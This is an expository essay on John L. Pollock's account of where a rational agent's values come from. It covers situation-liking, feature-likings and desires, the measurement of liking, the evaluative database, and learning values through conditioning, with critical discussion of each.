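# John L. Pollock on where a rational agent's values come from

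## The agent Pollock wanted to build and why it needs values

John L. Pollock was a philosopher at the University of Arizona who tried to describe rational thought precisely enough for a computer to carry it out. Most of his work was about how an agent, human or artificial, should form beliefs by reasoning from what it perceives, and when it should revise them. But an agent also has to decide what to do, and for that it must value some outcomes more than others. Between 1993 and 2006, Pollock developed an account in which these values come from a feeling he called situation-liking, which is how much the agent likes its present situation. The agent's tastes, goals and plans are all to be judged by that feeling, so an agent has reason to give up a goal if it finds that the goal does not lead to situations it likes.

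In *Evaluative Cognition* (2001), Pollock noted that philosophers of value mostly ask what value is, which gives an engineer little help in building an agent. AI researchers generally assumed that an agent could attach values to states of affairs and did not ask how it came by them. Pollock set the metaphysics aside. He used "value" to mean whatever an agent's assessments of goals and plans measure, and set out to explain how the agent arrives at those assessments.

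### OSCAR and the design approach

Pollock studied physics, philosophy and mathematics before he took a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley, according to his home page, *John L. Pollock*. In the mid-1980s he began the OSCAR Project to develop a general theory of rationality, covering both belief and action, and a program that would apply the theory to actual problems. David Hitchcock (1999) opened *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* by remarking that Pollock was trying to build a person. Hitchcock meant this fairly literally, since Pollock believed that such a system would have thoughts and feelings much as people do, and the same moral standing. The core of the program was a reasoner. On values, Pollock's main claim in 2001 was only that it should be possible to build an agent that works as he described.

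In *Rational Cognition*, an undated book draft, Pollock argued that philosophy and AI each have something the other lacks. Engineers building a system for a narrow task know which answers they want from it. As the task widens, they can no longer say in advance what the right output is, so they need a general account of what makes a decision rational. Philosophers test their theories by thinking through very small examples. AI researchers had already learned that programs that did well on toy problems, such as stacking children's blocks on a table, often failed on problems of realistic size. Pollock reported that his own theories almost always failed the first time he implemented them as programs, and that he dropped some of them as a result.

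Pollock approached rationality by asking how to design an agent that copes with a complicated world by thinking, including what parts it must have and which arrangements would fail. He called this outlook the "design stance", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It frees the theory from some accidents of human psychology. For example, people do not seem to have modus tollens (the step from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is not wet" to "it did not rain") as a built-in rule of inference, and have to learn it. A machine would not be irrational just because it had that rule built in.

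The agent's purpose does not matter much either. Pollock's example was a kamikaze robot, whose designers do not want it to survive or reproduce. It would still probably do better if it could represent the world in a sophisticated way and plan far ahead.

This method has a weakness, visible in the abstract of Pollock's *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993). There he derived much of the structure of rationality as the only *apparent* solution to various problems of logic and feasibility. That claim depends on what designers can think of at the time. It may well be right, but it would no longer hold if somebody solved the same problem another way.

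### The loop

The agent Pollock had in mind repeats a cycle. It forms beliefs about its surroundings, and it likes or dislikes the world as those beliefs represent it. If it doesn't entirely like the world, it plans a change, acts on the plan, and forms new beliefs about the result. Someone who comes home to a cold house goes through this cycle without noticing. She believes the heating is off, dislikes the cold, decides to start the boiler, presses the switch, and listens for whether it has lit. If it hasn't, she starts again. Pollock called this cycle the doxastic-conative loop. "Doxastic" means related to belief, and "conative" means related to liking, wanting and striving.

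Pollock separated the thinking that produces beliefs (epistemic cognition) from the thinking that produces action (practical cognition), and he argued for this by comparing how each should handle a tie. If two people you trust equally disagree about whether it is raining, you should believe neither and wait for more evidence. But in the medieval story of Buridan's ass, the animal starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either one. Suspending judgement there is ridiculous, and a sensible agent would pick a bale at random.

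Within the loop, beliefs serve action, and Pollock held that the whole point of epistemic cognition is to help the agent with practical problems. Hitchcock thought this too strong. He pointed to the ancient Greek cosmologists, who wanted to know the earth's shape and why it stays where it is, with no practical use in mind. Hitchcock is surely right about the Greeks, but his objection barely weakens the account of values, since an agent could like finding things out just as it likes being warm.

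Any real agent has to run this loop while knowing very little. In *OSCAR*, a late overview of the system, Pollock gave the example of adopting a kitten. People manage to choose one without knowing everything relevant about every kitten in the world. An agent in this position has to reason defeasibly, which means accepting conclusions that its evidence doesn't guarantee until a specific reason against them turns up. For example, if something looks red, you conclude that it is red. If you then notice a red lamp shining on it, you withdraw the conclusion, though it may still be red. Pollock thought that nearly everything we believe rests on this kind of reasoning, and he made it the centre of OSCAR.

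The agent is also short of time. A fielder who tried to catch a baseball by reasoning about parabolas would be too slow. He relies instead on what Pollock calls a Q&I module ("quick and inflexible"), a special-purpose mental process that predicts the ball's path almost at once. The module is fast partly because it makes assumptions about the world, in this case that nothing is in the ball's way. If the ball is going to hit a tree, the module doesn't help until the fielder sees the new path. As an example involving action, Hitchcock's *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002) points out that people pull a hand back from a flame without deliberating, and would like the world much less if they had to think first.

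Explicit reasoning is slow but flexible. In his lecture slide *Rational Agents*, Pollock assigned it to handle whatever the modules do not cover and to override them when they go wrong. This division matters for values because Pollock thought that people also use modules to estimate the worth of a plan, and seldom calculate it explicitly.

### The two jobs of values

The agent uses its values at two points in the loop, when it selects goals and when it judges plans. To define goals, Pollock distinguished between situation tokens and situation types. A token is one way the world might be, complete in every detail, while a type is a partial description that many tokens fit. For example, "I am eating vanilla ice cream" describes a type that fits worlds where it is raining in Lisbon and worlds where it is dry there.

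A goal is a type that the agent values and that, as far as the agent can tell, will not or may not come about unless the agent acts. However much someone values tomorrow's sunrise, she doesn't need to make it a goal, because she expects it to happen without her.

Plans need a wider assessment because they have effects besides reaching their goals. Driving across town for ice cream uses petrol and takes half an hour, and it may also lead to a chance meeting with a friend. Pollock called the unwelcome side effects execution costs, and he counted the welcome ones in the plan's favour even if nobody had aimed at them. The value of the goal can also depend on how the agent reaches it. In his example, an agent wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a playful friend offers to supply it if the agent eats a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle achieves the goal, but it is not a very good plan because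 ice cream is worth much less straight after a pickle.

An agent rarely knows how a plan will turn out, so it has to judge the plan by its expected value, which is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a picnic is worth 10 to you if the day stays dry and −5 if it rains, and the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Then the expected value of going is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. If an afternoon at home is worth 4, going is the better plan. But if you hate getting wet so much that a rainy picnic is worth −20, the expected value of going falls to 1, and staying at home is better.

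In both versions, you rank the dry picnic first, staying home second and the wet picnic third, but the gaps in value between them differ. So an agent that judges plans in this way needs a cardinal measure of value, a scale on which it can add amounts and compare differences. Finishing times in a race are on such a scale. They can show that the winner was two seconds ahead of one runner and a minute ahead of another, which the finishing order alone can't.

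Pollock remarked that selecting goals requires less than judging plans. The agent only has to know that a situation type has positive value, and he thought this required at most a ranking. (Strictly, the ranking would need a marked neutral point, since order alone does not show where good stops and bad begins.) The task of judging plans therefore determines what kind of values the agent needs. It also requires the agent itself to have access to the amounts of value, because the agent is the one deciding. It would not be enough for an observer to show that some cardinal scale fits the agent's choices.

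### Why the agent needs goals

Pollock rightly found these two uses of values "strangely disparate". The agent ultimately needs a good plan, and whether a plan is good depends on all its effects, not just the value of its goal, as the pickle example shows. Why, then, does the agent need goals, when it could build plans directly, compute their expected values, and adopt the best?

One family of AI programs, the Markov decision planners, did more or less that. Such a planner builds a tree whose nodes are possible states of the world and whose links are actions, each with a probability of leading from one state to another. The programmer supplies a function that gives every state a value, and the planner searches the tree for an optimal policy, a single global plan that prescribes the best action in every state. The planner doesn't use goals, and only total states of the world have values.

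Pollock objected to the size of the tree. He took an estimate of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe and assumed that each has only 16 possible states. The universe then has 16 raised to the power 10^78 possible states, a number with more digits than there are particles. Nobody would plan in that much detail, so he made the problem much easier by supposing that only 300 features of the world bear on what the agent should do, and that each is a plain yes or no. An optimal policy would still have to prescribe an action for each of 2^300 states, which is about 10^90, or a trillion times the number of particles. Real life would require more than 300 yes-or-no features, because many of the things that matter, such as distance, vary continuously.

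Making up plans at random and scoring them would be no better, since there are far too many candidates. An agent therefore has to ignore most of the world. It picks out parts that it can affect and whose change tends to make the whole better or worse, and it adopts changing one of those parts as a goal. It then works backwards from the goal, finding what would bring about each step until it reaches something it can do now. If the resulting plan can be expected to achieve a valued goal, the agent may defeasibly assume that the plan has positive expected value, unless the drawbacks of carrying it out far outweigh the value of the goal. On this view, goals direct the agent's search towards plans worth evaluating, but the agent still relies on the full evaluation to make the final decision.

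This argument is convincing against the planners of 2001, at least those that list every state. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, writes that the field of systems that learn from reward by trial and error has succeeded beyond what most people could have predicted. These systems now avoid the list by using a neural network, which takes a description of the present state and outputs an action (a learned policy) or an estimate of the value still to come (a learned value function). The network generalises from the states in its training to similar ones, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each.

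These networks abstract away most of the detail in the world, as Pollock thought any real agent must, but they need not do it by setting goals and planning towards them. So the size of the tree shows only that an agent needs some way to avoid considering everything, not that it needs goals. Explicit goals are one good way to do this.

### The four texts

Pollock introduced the loop in the 1993 paper, in the journal *Cognitive Science*. In *Cognitive Carpentry*, Pollock (1995) built an architecture around it that covers the logic of defeasible reasoning, planning and action. By Hitchcock's count, the practical side of that architecture needs seven kinds of mental state: beliefs, intentions, two kinds of liking and three kinds of desire. Older theories used only beliefs and desires. *Evaluative Cognition*, a forty-page paper published in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2001, is about where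 an agent's values come from and how the agent can store and use them.

The last of the four, *Thinking about Acting* (2006), is a book on decision making for agents with limited memory and computing power. Pollock devoted the first of its three parts to values and again covered much of the material in the 2001 paper, including the loop and the Q&I modules. He also renamed situation-liking "state liking". Adam Morton used the new term in his review of the book, so readers of the paper and later discussion will find two names for the same feeling.

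## Situation-likings, feature-likings and desires

Pollock's account of values depends on distinguishing three states that people often confuse. A desire sets a goal for the agent to pursue. A feature-liking is an attitude of liking or disliking a kind of situation, such as eating Greek food, to use Pollock's example. Situation-liking is how much the agent likes its present situation. The three usually occur together, as when someone who likes Greek food wants to go out for it and enjoys the evening. Pollock built his argument on cases where one occurs without another.

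### Wanting what you won't enjoy

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that practical reasoning starts from desires and that reason only serves them. Pollock answered with the case of a woman who strongly wants to travel abroad because she expects to enjoy it. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and being surrounded by strangers speaking a foreign language frightens her. Her desire soon disappears, and we would think her irrational if it didn't.

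Part of her mistake was about what travel involves. A trip has many possible outcomes, and she hadn't imagined the cramped seats or the days of jet lag. A follower of Hume can accept this, since Hume allowed that a passion may rest on a false belief, and can reply that basic desires are for things we want for their own sake, which travel is not. Pollock therefore turned to the woman's desire to eat foreign food. She had overlooked nothing when she imagined eating it, but she was wrong about whether she would like it. So we can be mistaken even when we desire something for its own sake.

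Another way to base value on desire, which Pollock associated with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is to say that the things with value are those you would desire if you knew all the relevant facts. But some desires persist even when you know those facts. The smell of a dish full of garlic can make you want it badly, even though you know that it won't taste as good as you imagine and will upset your stomach. Addiction is a more serious example. Hitchcock points out that addicts often recognise that they would be better off without the craving, and he considers it a great strength of Pollock's theory that it allows for this.

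A person can also enjoy something without wanting it. Pollock always enjoyed skiing when he went, but for some reason knowing this didn't make him want to go, which he considered irrational. Tom Christiano pointed out that people sometimes get around the problem by relying on a different desire. If a friend suggests a ski trip, you can agree, knowing that you will go because you don't want to disappoint the friend, and that you will enjoy it once you are there.

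A fully rational agent wouldn't need such tricks. It would start wanting something when it learned that it would like that thing, and stop when it learned that it wouldn't. According to Hitchcock, Pollock noted in *Cognitive Carpentry* that people are not fully rational in either respect.

### Liking what you don't enjoy

Pollock also rejected the suggestion that, if desires depend on what we expect to like, the starting point is the agent's likes and dislikes for kinds of situation. He used a second version of the traveller example, in which she has the money to keep going and flies all over the world for some years. She never enjoys it, but she hasn't noticed. If you ask her whether she likes foreign travel, she says she really does.

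Pollock thought she is right in one sense, because she does have the attitude of liking travel. But "she enjoys travel" can also be a statistical claim, that travelling tends to cause her to enjoy herself, and that claim is false. People can be unaware of such regularities in themselves, just as they can be unaware of what causes their headaches.

A feature-liking works much like a belief that situations of a certain kind will tend to make you like your situation, and the same evidence counts against both. They are still different states, because you can have one without the other. Suppose the traveller realises that her trips always make her unhappy but still feels fond of travel. Pollock thinks she should treat travel as having negative value and regard her fondness as an error. She may find that difficult. In *Irrationality and Cognition*, Pollock traced practical irrationality to a general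 difficulty people have in overriding feature-likings acquired through conditioning.

### The argument that situation-liking comes last

These cases support an argument with four premises:

1. If an agent ought to give up one evaluation because it conflicts with another, its valuing doesn't start from the evaluation it ought to give up.
2. An agent ought to give up a desire if it finds that it wouldn't like getting what it desires.
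3. An agent ought to give up a feature-liking if it finds that situations of that kind don't cause it to like its situation.
4. There is no further attitude by which the agent could criticise its situation-liking in the same way.

It follows that situation-liking is the final standard for evaluation. The example of the two travellers makes the second and third premises hard to deny, at least in ordinary cases. The fourth is much less secure, because Pollock supports it mainly by failing to find anything more basic than situation-liking.

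Suppose a man feels pleasure whenever a rival's book gets a bad review, but thinks he shouldn't. He seems to be criticising his situation-liking by appeal to something else he values. Pollock could reply that the man also dislikes being spiteful, and that this dislike already lowers his overall liking for his situation. That reply works if the dislike really does spoil the pleasure. But if the pleasure is much stronger, and the man still judges that he shouldn't seek out such moments, Pollock has to say that the judgement is mistaken, whereas many people would say that the liking is.

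### A feeling without an object

Feature-likings are always about something. Pollock tried to work out what situation-liking is about and concluded that it has no object, even though it would be natural to expect one in a liking for one's current situation.

Pollock began by suggesting that the object of a situation-liking is the whole possible world in which the agent lives. A possible world includes all truths about the past, present and future, so it doesn't change from day to day, but your situation-liking does. While a dentist is filling your tooth, you may like your situation less than you will tomorrow. Tomorrow you will remember the dentist and still take yourself to live in the same world, so the difference can't come from a change in which world you think you are in.

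What is true of the world at one instant seems too little to be the object of a situation-liking, because the things people care about take time, and how much you like your situation now often depends on what you expect to happen next. One could also make the object the whole world paired with a time, but Pollock regarded that as a technical trick that explains nothing.

Pollock decided that situation-liking is a feeling whose degree varies over time. He compared it to depression and to the kind of fear you can feel without being afraid of anything in particular. He doubted that it is the same as happiness, enjoyment or any other feeling with a familiar name. He described it as a conglomerate of all our positive feelings, and thought it could be defined more precisely only by its role, which is to supply the basic assessments of value when we judge goals and plans. He also held that people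 can introspect it, though not infallibly.

### The comparison with Bentham

Pollock admitted that at this point his theory looks a lot like that of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who held that only happiness has value in itself. The abstract of his 2006 book again calls the theory "somewhat reminiscent of Bentham". But Bentham was making a claim about what is good, whereas Pollock had set that question aside and claimed only that people's thinking treats situation-liking as the source of value.

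Someone could accept this description but add that people's thinking is wrong, and that knowledge or justice is valuable whether or not anybody likes it. Pollock was sympathetic to the idea that situation-liking really is the source of value, but he did not argue for it. He also differs from Bentham in that his agent consults only its own situation-liking, while Bentham wanted to add up the happiness of everyone affected.

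### False beliefs and the experience machine

How much you like your situation depends heavily on what you believe about it, and your beliefs may be false. Pollock discussed this using the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine can make the world seem any way you choose, and once inside, you don't know you are in it. Suppose you want to construct a unified field theory for physics, but this is beyond your ability. The machine could convince you that you had succeeded, and you would be very content. Pollock thought this was surely no reason to get in, because he wanted to construct the theory, not just to think he had.

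Pollock therefore made situation-liking a defeasible reason for valuing a situation. If you discover that your liking depended on a false belief or on ignorance of some fact, you lose that reason, and you should instead value the situation as much as you would have liked it if you had been better informed. If you later learn more, the value based on the fuller information takes precedence. Pollock held that a rational agent tries to make its situation more likable, whereas the machine leads you to like your situation better without making it more likable.

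This works well for false beliefs, but ignorance is harder to handle. Someone halfway through a detective novel enjoys it partly because she doesn't know who the murderer is. If we judge her evening by how much she would like it knowing everything relevant, the novel loses much of its value, which is absurd. Pollock could reply that her ignorance is part of the situation, and that she would still approve of the situation if she knew all the facts. But then he needs to distinguish her ignorance from that of the physicist in the machine. It may matter that she knows the author is hiding something, whereas the physicist doesn't know that anything is hidden.

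### An agent that changes what it likes

The 2001 paper does not discuss a harder case, in which the physicist stays out of the machine and takes a pill that makes him like whatever is true. He knows he has no unified field theory, but he is now delighted not to have one. All his beliefs about his situation are correct, so Pollock's correction leaves his liking unchanged. His fully informed situation-liking is as high as it could be, so taking the pill would seem to be an excellent plan on the 2001 account. An artificial agent that could rewrite its own tendencies to like and dislike things could do the same without a pill.

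Pollock judged a plan by how much the agent would like its situation at each moment for the rest of its life. The physicist hates the idea of the pill before he takes it, but this counts against taking it only until the pill removes his disgust.

Pollock could avoid this by having agents judge the future by what they like and dislike when they choose. That would count against the pill, but also against acquiring new tastes. Someone who can't stand opera, but would come to love it after a few evenings, would have no reason to go unless she already cared about enjoying it later. To allow the opera and rule out the pill, an agent needs a standard for judging changes in what it likes. That standard can't be the amount of liking a change produces, because it would favor taking the pill.

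### Measuring situation-liking

Judging plans requires a cardinal measure of liking, but people don't find numbers when they introspect. Hitchcock calls this an obvious objection and describes Pollock's answer in *Cognitive Carpentry* that people have a "quantitative feel" for how much they like a situation. Pollock thought that someone who liked situation *a* more than *b*, and *c* more than *d*, could tell which difference was bigger. They could tell, for instance, that *L*(*a*) − *L*(*b*) > *L*(*c*) − *L*(*d*), where *L* is how likable a situation is.

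Comparisons like this can produce a scale. Suppose a day at the beach is better than a day at work by as much as a day at work is better than a day of toothache. If we give the toothache 0 and the beach 10, the day at work must get 5. If dinner with friends is halfway between work and the beach, it gets 7.5. The choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

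Any method of this kind has to assume that the comparisons are consistent with one another. Suppose the beach beats work by more than a concert beats a walk, and work beats toothache by more than the walk beats a traffic jam. Then the beach has to beat toothache by more than the concert beats the traffic jam. People's feelings may not be that consistent. Hitchcock found it plausible that people can make the individual comparisons, but doubted that the further assumptions Pollock needed were justified.

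The arbitrary zero causes another problem because Pollock wanted to add up situation-liking over the agent's remaining life. If two plans would leave you with equally long lives, moving the whole scale up by one point per year adds the same amount to both totals. But if one plan would give you ten more years, that plan gains ten more points than the other, which could change their ranking. So the scale needs a real neutral point, at which you neither like nor dislike your situation. People may well have a rough sense of where that is, but they can't find it just by comparing differences.

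In 2001, Pollock compared liking to the perception of length. You can see that one line is twice as long as another without knowing the length of either in centimetres. Pollock called the mental representations behind such judgements "analogue". People can also draw a shape whose area is roughly the average of the areas of three irregular shapes, which would be very laborious by measurement. Rulers make us more precise, but they depend on our already having this ability. You can't make a ruler out of silly putty because it doesn't keep its length, and you need some way of telling that a ruler does before you can use rulers to check anything.

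Pollock thought that people judge their likings in the same way. They can tell whether they like one thing a lot better than another or only a little better, which takes more than a ranking. Hitchcock was somewhat surprised to find that the people he asked had no trouble rating how good they were feeling on a scale of 1 to 10.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that we don't introspect numbers. It doesn't show that the judgements are accurate, or that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. We can't check a comparison between last Tuesday's mood and today's by putting them side by side, as we can with two lines. Pollock accepted that the judgements are imprecise and suggested that choices between gambles might provide a better measure, but he didn't work out the details. An artificial agent avoids most of this difficulty, because its designer can give it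 direct access to a number.

### Is this hedonism?

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Pollock's theory looks like a version of it, and Morton wrote in his review that, to a first approximation, state liking is pleasure. If so, the theory faces the usual objections. People seem to want many things besides pleasure for their own sake, and often get pleasure from them only because they already wanted them. For example, a father may be relieved that his daughter's fever has gone down, but only because he wanted her to be well.

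The best reply starts from the fact that situation-liking covers more than bodily comfort. Hitchcock argues that people too easily think of pleasure and pain in terms of bodily comforts, which are only part of a good life. John Stuart Mill said he would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied pig. Pollock's agent can agree, because it may like the situation of a dissatisfied Socrates better. Pollock can also distinguish what an agent aims at from how it judges its aims. The father's goal is his daughter's recovery. He judges how much that matters to him by his situation-liking, which needn't be what he is trying to produce. The experience machine supports this reading, since Pollock would have refused a pleasant illusion of success.

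If this reply counts every favourable attitude as situation-liking, then it is trivial that people value what they like. The garlic dish and skiing examples keep the theory from being trivial, because in them people desire what they won't like, or like what they don't desire. But Pollock is then making a substantial claim about human psychology, that a feeling overrides everything else people value. He defended it in 2001 with everyday examples and his own introspection, which show that enjoyment often corrects desire, but not that it always prevails. Even if the claim is false of people, that doesn't affect his claim that one could build an agent that works this way.

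### The indifferent parent

Hitchcock makes a different complaint, that the agent is egoistic and, "morally speaking," a "monster." Pollock's theory does allow for an agent that cares about more than its own comfort. Most parents, for example, would like their situation better if their baby were healthy than if it were sick, quite apart from any inconvenience to themselves. But in the theory the baby's health counts only because the parent happens to like it. If a parent didn't care either way, the theory would give us no grounds for calling this indifference irrational.

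The correction for false beliefs helps when a parent is indifferent only because he thinks the baby isn't suffering, since learning that it is gives him a reason to change his mind. Pollock also thought that an agent could have built-in responses to moral aspects of its circumstances, as people seem to. Such responses would make indifferent parents rare, but a parent who lacked them and knew all the facts would still make no mistake by the theory's standards.

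Pollock's best defence is that he was describing rationality, and a perfectly rational parent can still be a terrible one. In his draft of *Rational Cognition*, Pollock wrote that nothing in the definition of practical thinking requires it to rest entirely on self-interest. Researchers usually study an agent on its own, where it has only self-interest to appeal to. Agents that live together have to cooperate, and he presumed that moral constraints help them do so. He thought it was a very interesting question how to build morality into an agent so that it affects what the agent does.

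This defence is convincing for a theory of how valuing works. It would fail if situation-liking were meant to settle what an agent ought to do, all things considered, because the baby's sickness gives the parent a reason to help whether or not the parent would like the result.

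## How values are stored and learned

An agent can feel how much it likes its present situation, but its plans concern situations it isn't in yet. To judge those plans, it needs a record of how much it tends to like situations of various kinds. Pollock called this record the evaluative database, and thought that in people it consists of their feature-likings. He had to explain what form the record takes and how an agent acquires it.

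### Why a ranking won't do

In 2006 Pollock wrote that most philosophers base an agent's values on its preferences, and that this is computationally impossible. A preference compares two things, such as tea and coffee, and an agent with consistent preferences can rank everything it cares about. Much of modern economics starts from such rankings because people can easily report what they prefer.

A ranking doesn't specify how much more one outcome is worth than another, but Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage independently showed that these amounts can be derived from preferences between gambles. If you are indifferent between a walk for certain and a coin toss between a day at the beach and a day at work, the walk's value must be halfway between the values of those two days. Pollock accepted the mathematics but pointed out that it shows only that a suitable scale exists. He asked whether an agent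 could actually store a ranking and compute its values from that.

Pollock argued that an agent couldn't store its values as a ranking of situations, because the ranking would have to include combinations. An agent that likes ice cream also likes ice cream on a rainy day and ice cream while a bus goes by, and each of these needs a place. Leaving out the situations the agent doesn't care about saves almost nothing, since nearly every long description contains something it does care about. Leaving out irrelevant additions helps more. If rain doesn't change how much the agent likes ice cream, the agent can give "ice cream in the rain" the same place as "ice cream" without listing it. But it must still list the combinations of things it values.

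Suppose an agent ranks ice cream first, a walk second and music third. This ranking doesn't show whether it would prefer the ice cream or the walk and the music together. If the three are worth 6, 4 and 3, it would prefer the walk and the music, which total 7. If they are worth 6, 2 and 1, it would prefer the ice cream. An agent that stores only the ranking therefore has to store its preference about the combination as well, while an agent that stores the numbers can work it out by adding them.

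### Checking the figures

Pollock's estimate of the size of the ranking contains a slip. He reused the 300 yes-or-no features from his argument against the planners, which give 600 "simple" situation types, two for each feature (present or absent). He supposed that the agent values 30 of the 600, but then calculated with 60, which gave 2^60 combinations instead of 2^30 (about a billion). He may have been thinking of 30 features that matter both when they are present and when they are absent. Even then 2^60 would be too high, because it includes combinations in which the same feature is both present and absent.

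Pollock also said that the ranking would be many orders of magnitude too large for the human brain, whose capacity he put at about 10^9 bits. But storing a billion combinations in order takes about 30 bits for each, or roughly four gigabytes in total, which is only about 30 times that capacity.

But Pollock thought that people must value at least 150 simple situation types, and probably far more. He gave the number of combinations as 2^300, the same as the number of states the planners faced. The right figure for 150 types is 2^150, or about 10^45. Though this is far smaller, a computer that wrote down a trillion entries a second would still need more than 10^25 years to list them all. An agent that stores numbers needs about 150 of them (Pollock said 300), plus some for exceptions. So his conclusion still holds after the correction, provided the agent values well over a few dozen things.

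The ranking becomes infinite when it has to cover quantities that vary continuously, such as distance. Pollock's example was an ice cream cone, which is worth much less on the moon than in your hand. An agent that uses numbers can store a formula that calculates the value from the distance.

Storing values as numbers takes less space than storing a ranking only if the values add up most of the time. If every combination had its own value, the agent would need as many numbers as there are places in the ranking. But the agent can store plenty of exceptions. There are 11,175 pairs among 150 things, and even a database with a separate entry for every pair would be tiny.

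### Does this show that preferences aren't basic?

Timothy Schroeder (2010), in *Desire and Pleasure in John Pollock's Thinking about Acting*, found a substantial strength in the book's elegant demonstration that desires must be more fundamental than preferences. In this debate, a "desire" is any attitude for or against a single thing, so the term includes Pollock's feature-likings. Armin Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires* (*Economics and Philosophy*), argued that computational efficiency can't settle whether desires or preferences are basic.

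Schulz seems to be right. An agent could store, for each of its 150 things, a gamble that it regards as equally good. For example, it might regard ice cream as just as good as a 60 per cent chance of a day at the beach. This is a comparison between two things. The agent needs only 150 such comparisons, and it can use Ramsey's method to turn them into numbers that it can add up. Pollock could reply that the 60 per cent is itself a stored value. But then his argument only rules out storing a ranking without amounts, and leaves open whether the amounts belong to single things or to comparisons between them. Evolution doesn't always find the most compact design, so the argument is weak evidence about how people work. It is much better as advice to someone building an agent, who can simply store amounts and compute preferences from them.

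### How the agent looks up a value

Each entry in the database assigns a value to a combination of features, such as eating ice cream after a pickle. The agent values alternatives joined by "or" by their expected value instead. If a drink is equally likely to be coffee worth 4 or tea worth 2, its expected value is 3.

If no part of a description has an entry, the agent values the description at 0. If several parts have entries, it adds their values, except that an entry for a combination replaces the entries for its parts. Suppose the agent has stored a value of 6 for ice cream and 1 for a dill pickle. With no other entries, it values the two together at 7. But if it has also stored a value of 2 for ice cream straight after a pickle, it uses that entry instead of the sum. Adding that it is Tuesday leaves the value at 2, because the agent has no entry for Tuesdays.

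When entries overlap, the agent has to avoid counting the same thing twice. Let *D* be a day at the seaside, *A* swimming and *B* eating fish and chips. Suppose the agent has stored *D* = 2, *A*&*D* = 5 and *B*&*D* = 4, and wants to know what it would be worth to do both at the seaside. Adding 5 and 4 counts the seaside twice, so the agent takes it off once:

*V*(*A*&*B*&*D*) = *V*(*A*&*D*) + *V*(*B*&*D*) − *V*(*D*) = 5 + 4 − 2 = 7

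The seaside contributes 2, swimming there adds 3, and fish and chips add another 2. When more entries overlap, the agent subtracts what each pair shares, adds back what each set of three shares, and so on.

If fish and chips taste better after a swim, 7 is too low, and the agent can store 8 for *A*&*B*&*D*. It then uses the new entry in later calculations. If building a sandcastle at the seaside has an entry of 3, a day with all of these is worth 8 + 3 − 2 = 9.

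### Why the sums are only defeasible

Pollock described these rules as a way of organising the database. They are not laws about value, and an agent that finds a combination whose value differs from the sum adds an entry for it. An entry may be missing because the sum is correct and did not need to be stored, or because the agent never learned the combination's actual value. Someone who has never tried ice cream after a pickle will calculate a value of 7, which is too high. The agent should therefore accept the calculated value only defeasibly.

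Pollock justified this by the way we reason about causes. We assume that one thing doesn't affect another unless we have reason to think it does, so an agent can give the value 0 to features it knows nothing about. We also assume that a causal process that works in one situation will still work when we learn more about the situation. If ice cream usually causes some liking and a swim causes some more, the agent can expect both amounts of liking on an afternoon that includes ice cream and a swim. Knowledge about a more specific situation takes precedence, so the agent uses the entry for a combination of features over the entries for the individual features.

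This also explains the problem with the pickle. Pollock attached amounts of value to the causal processes that lead to liking. These values combine much like the areas of two overlapping rugs, which together cover the sum of their areas minus the overlap. The taste of the pickle stops the process by which ice cream usually pleases, so the total value is lower than you would expect from the two descriptions.

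Such interference is common. A second bowl of ice cream is worth less than the first, yet adding the values would put ten bowls at 60. The database can handle this with an entry whose value depends on the number of bowls, and an agent could learn that entry from a few attempts. Addition is riskier when the first mistake is serious, as when someone takes two medicines that are safe separately but dangerous together. Her database has no entry for the combination, so she has to hear about the danger from somebody else or work it out beforehand.

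### Why designers can't just type in the values

The easiest way to fill the database would be for the designer to write the entries. Pollock thought this might work for a simple agent in narrow surroundings. But an entry is useful only if the agent can think about the situation it describes. To make an agent value democracy, we must first give it the concept, and it is hard to see how it could have that concept without knowing a good deal about the world. Pollock doubted that the concepts of "mother" and "father" would be much simpler.

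The designer could try to build in the necessary knowledge too. Pollock cited the Cyc project, an attempt to construct such a model of the world, to show how hard this is. He also thought the resulting agent would be brittle, because it couldn't function in a world that differed from its built-in model. He thought it likely that an agent operating in unrestricted surroundings must learn its concepts, as people do, and acquire its values along with them, but he admitted that he couldn't prove this without a general theory of concepts.

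Another possibility is that the agent discovers which things are objectively good. Pollock replied that nobody has given a plausible account of how an agent could learn this, so the suggestion doesn't help anyone build an agent.

The democracy example shows that an agent can't value democracy before it has the concept. It doesn't show that the value must come from the agent's own liking, since a designer could wait until the agent had learned what democracy is and then add the entry. The designer couldn't do this for things they never thought of, and the agent would have no standard for correcting a mistaken entry. Pollock wanted agents to be able to correct their values, but a designer who was confident about democracy might prefer an agent that couldn't.

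### From hunger to democracy

Pollock held that situation-liking results from conative dispositions, which are tendencies to like or dislike one's situation in response to a bodily state or a belief. Several can be active at once, and their effects combine into one overall degree of liking. If they all responded to beliefs, the problem about concepts would return, so Pollock started with dispositions that respond to bodily states. Hunger, thirst, tiredness and pain can change how much an agent likes its situation without involving any beliefs. For example, a newborn baby can dislike being hungry even if it has no concept of food.

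Beliefs begin to matter through conditioning, in which an agent comes to like or dislike something neutral because it occurs together with something the agent already likes or dislikes. A baby that has often seen a bottle just before being fed becomes happier at the sight of it. Pollock saw no alternative to conditioning, since the bodily responses involve no concepts for the agent to reason with. He called it a rather crude mechanism, and accepted that an agent could come to value something as abstract as democracy only through a long chain of causes. For example, a farmer might come to dislike the sight of an official who seized her harvest and left her hungry. If voters then remove him and the next harvests stay in the village, news of an election might begin to please her.

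Pollock remarked in 2001 that appeals to conditioning had fallen out of favour in cognitive psychology because earlier psychologists had tried to explain all of cognition with it. Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) described a "rather remarkable resurgence" of interest, over the previous decade or so, in evaluative conditioning, where people form or change an attitude to something because it appears together with things they find good or bad. So Pollock was relying on a process that psychologists took seriously, although Jones and colleagues were still asking how the liking spreads. But the farmer's case is far from what this research describes, and many people value democracy without ever having gone hungry under another system.

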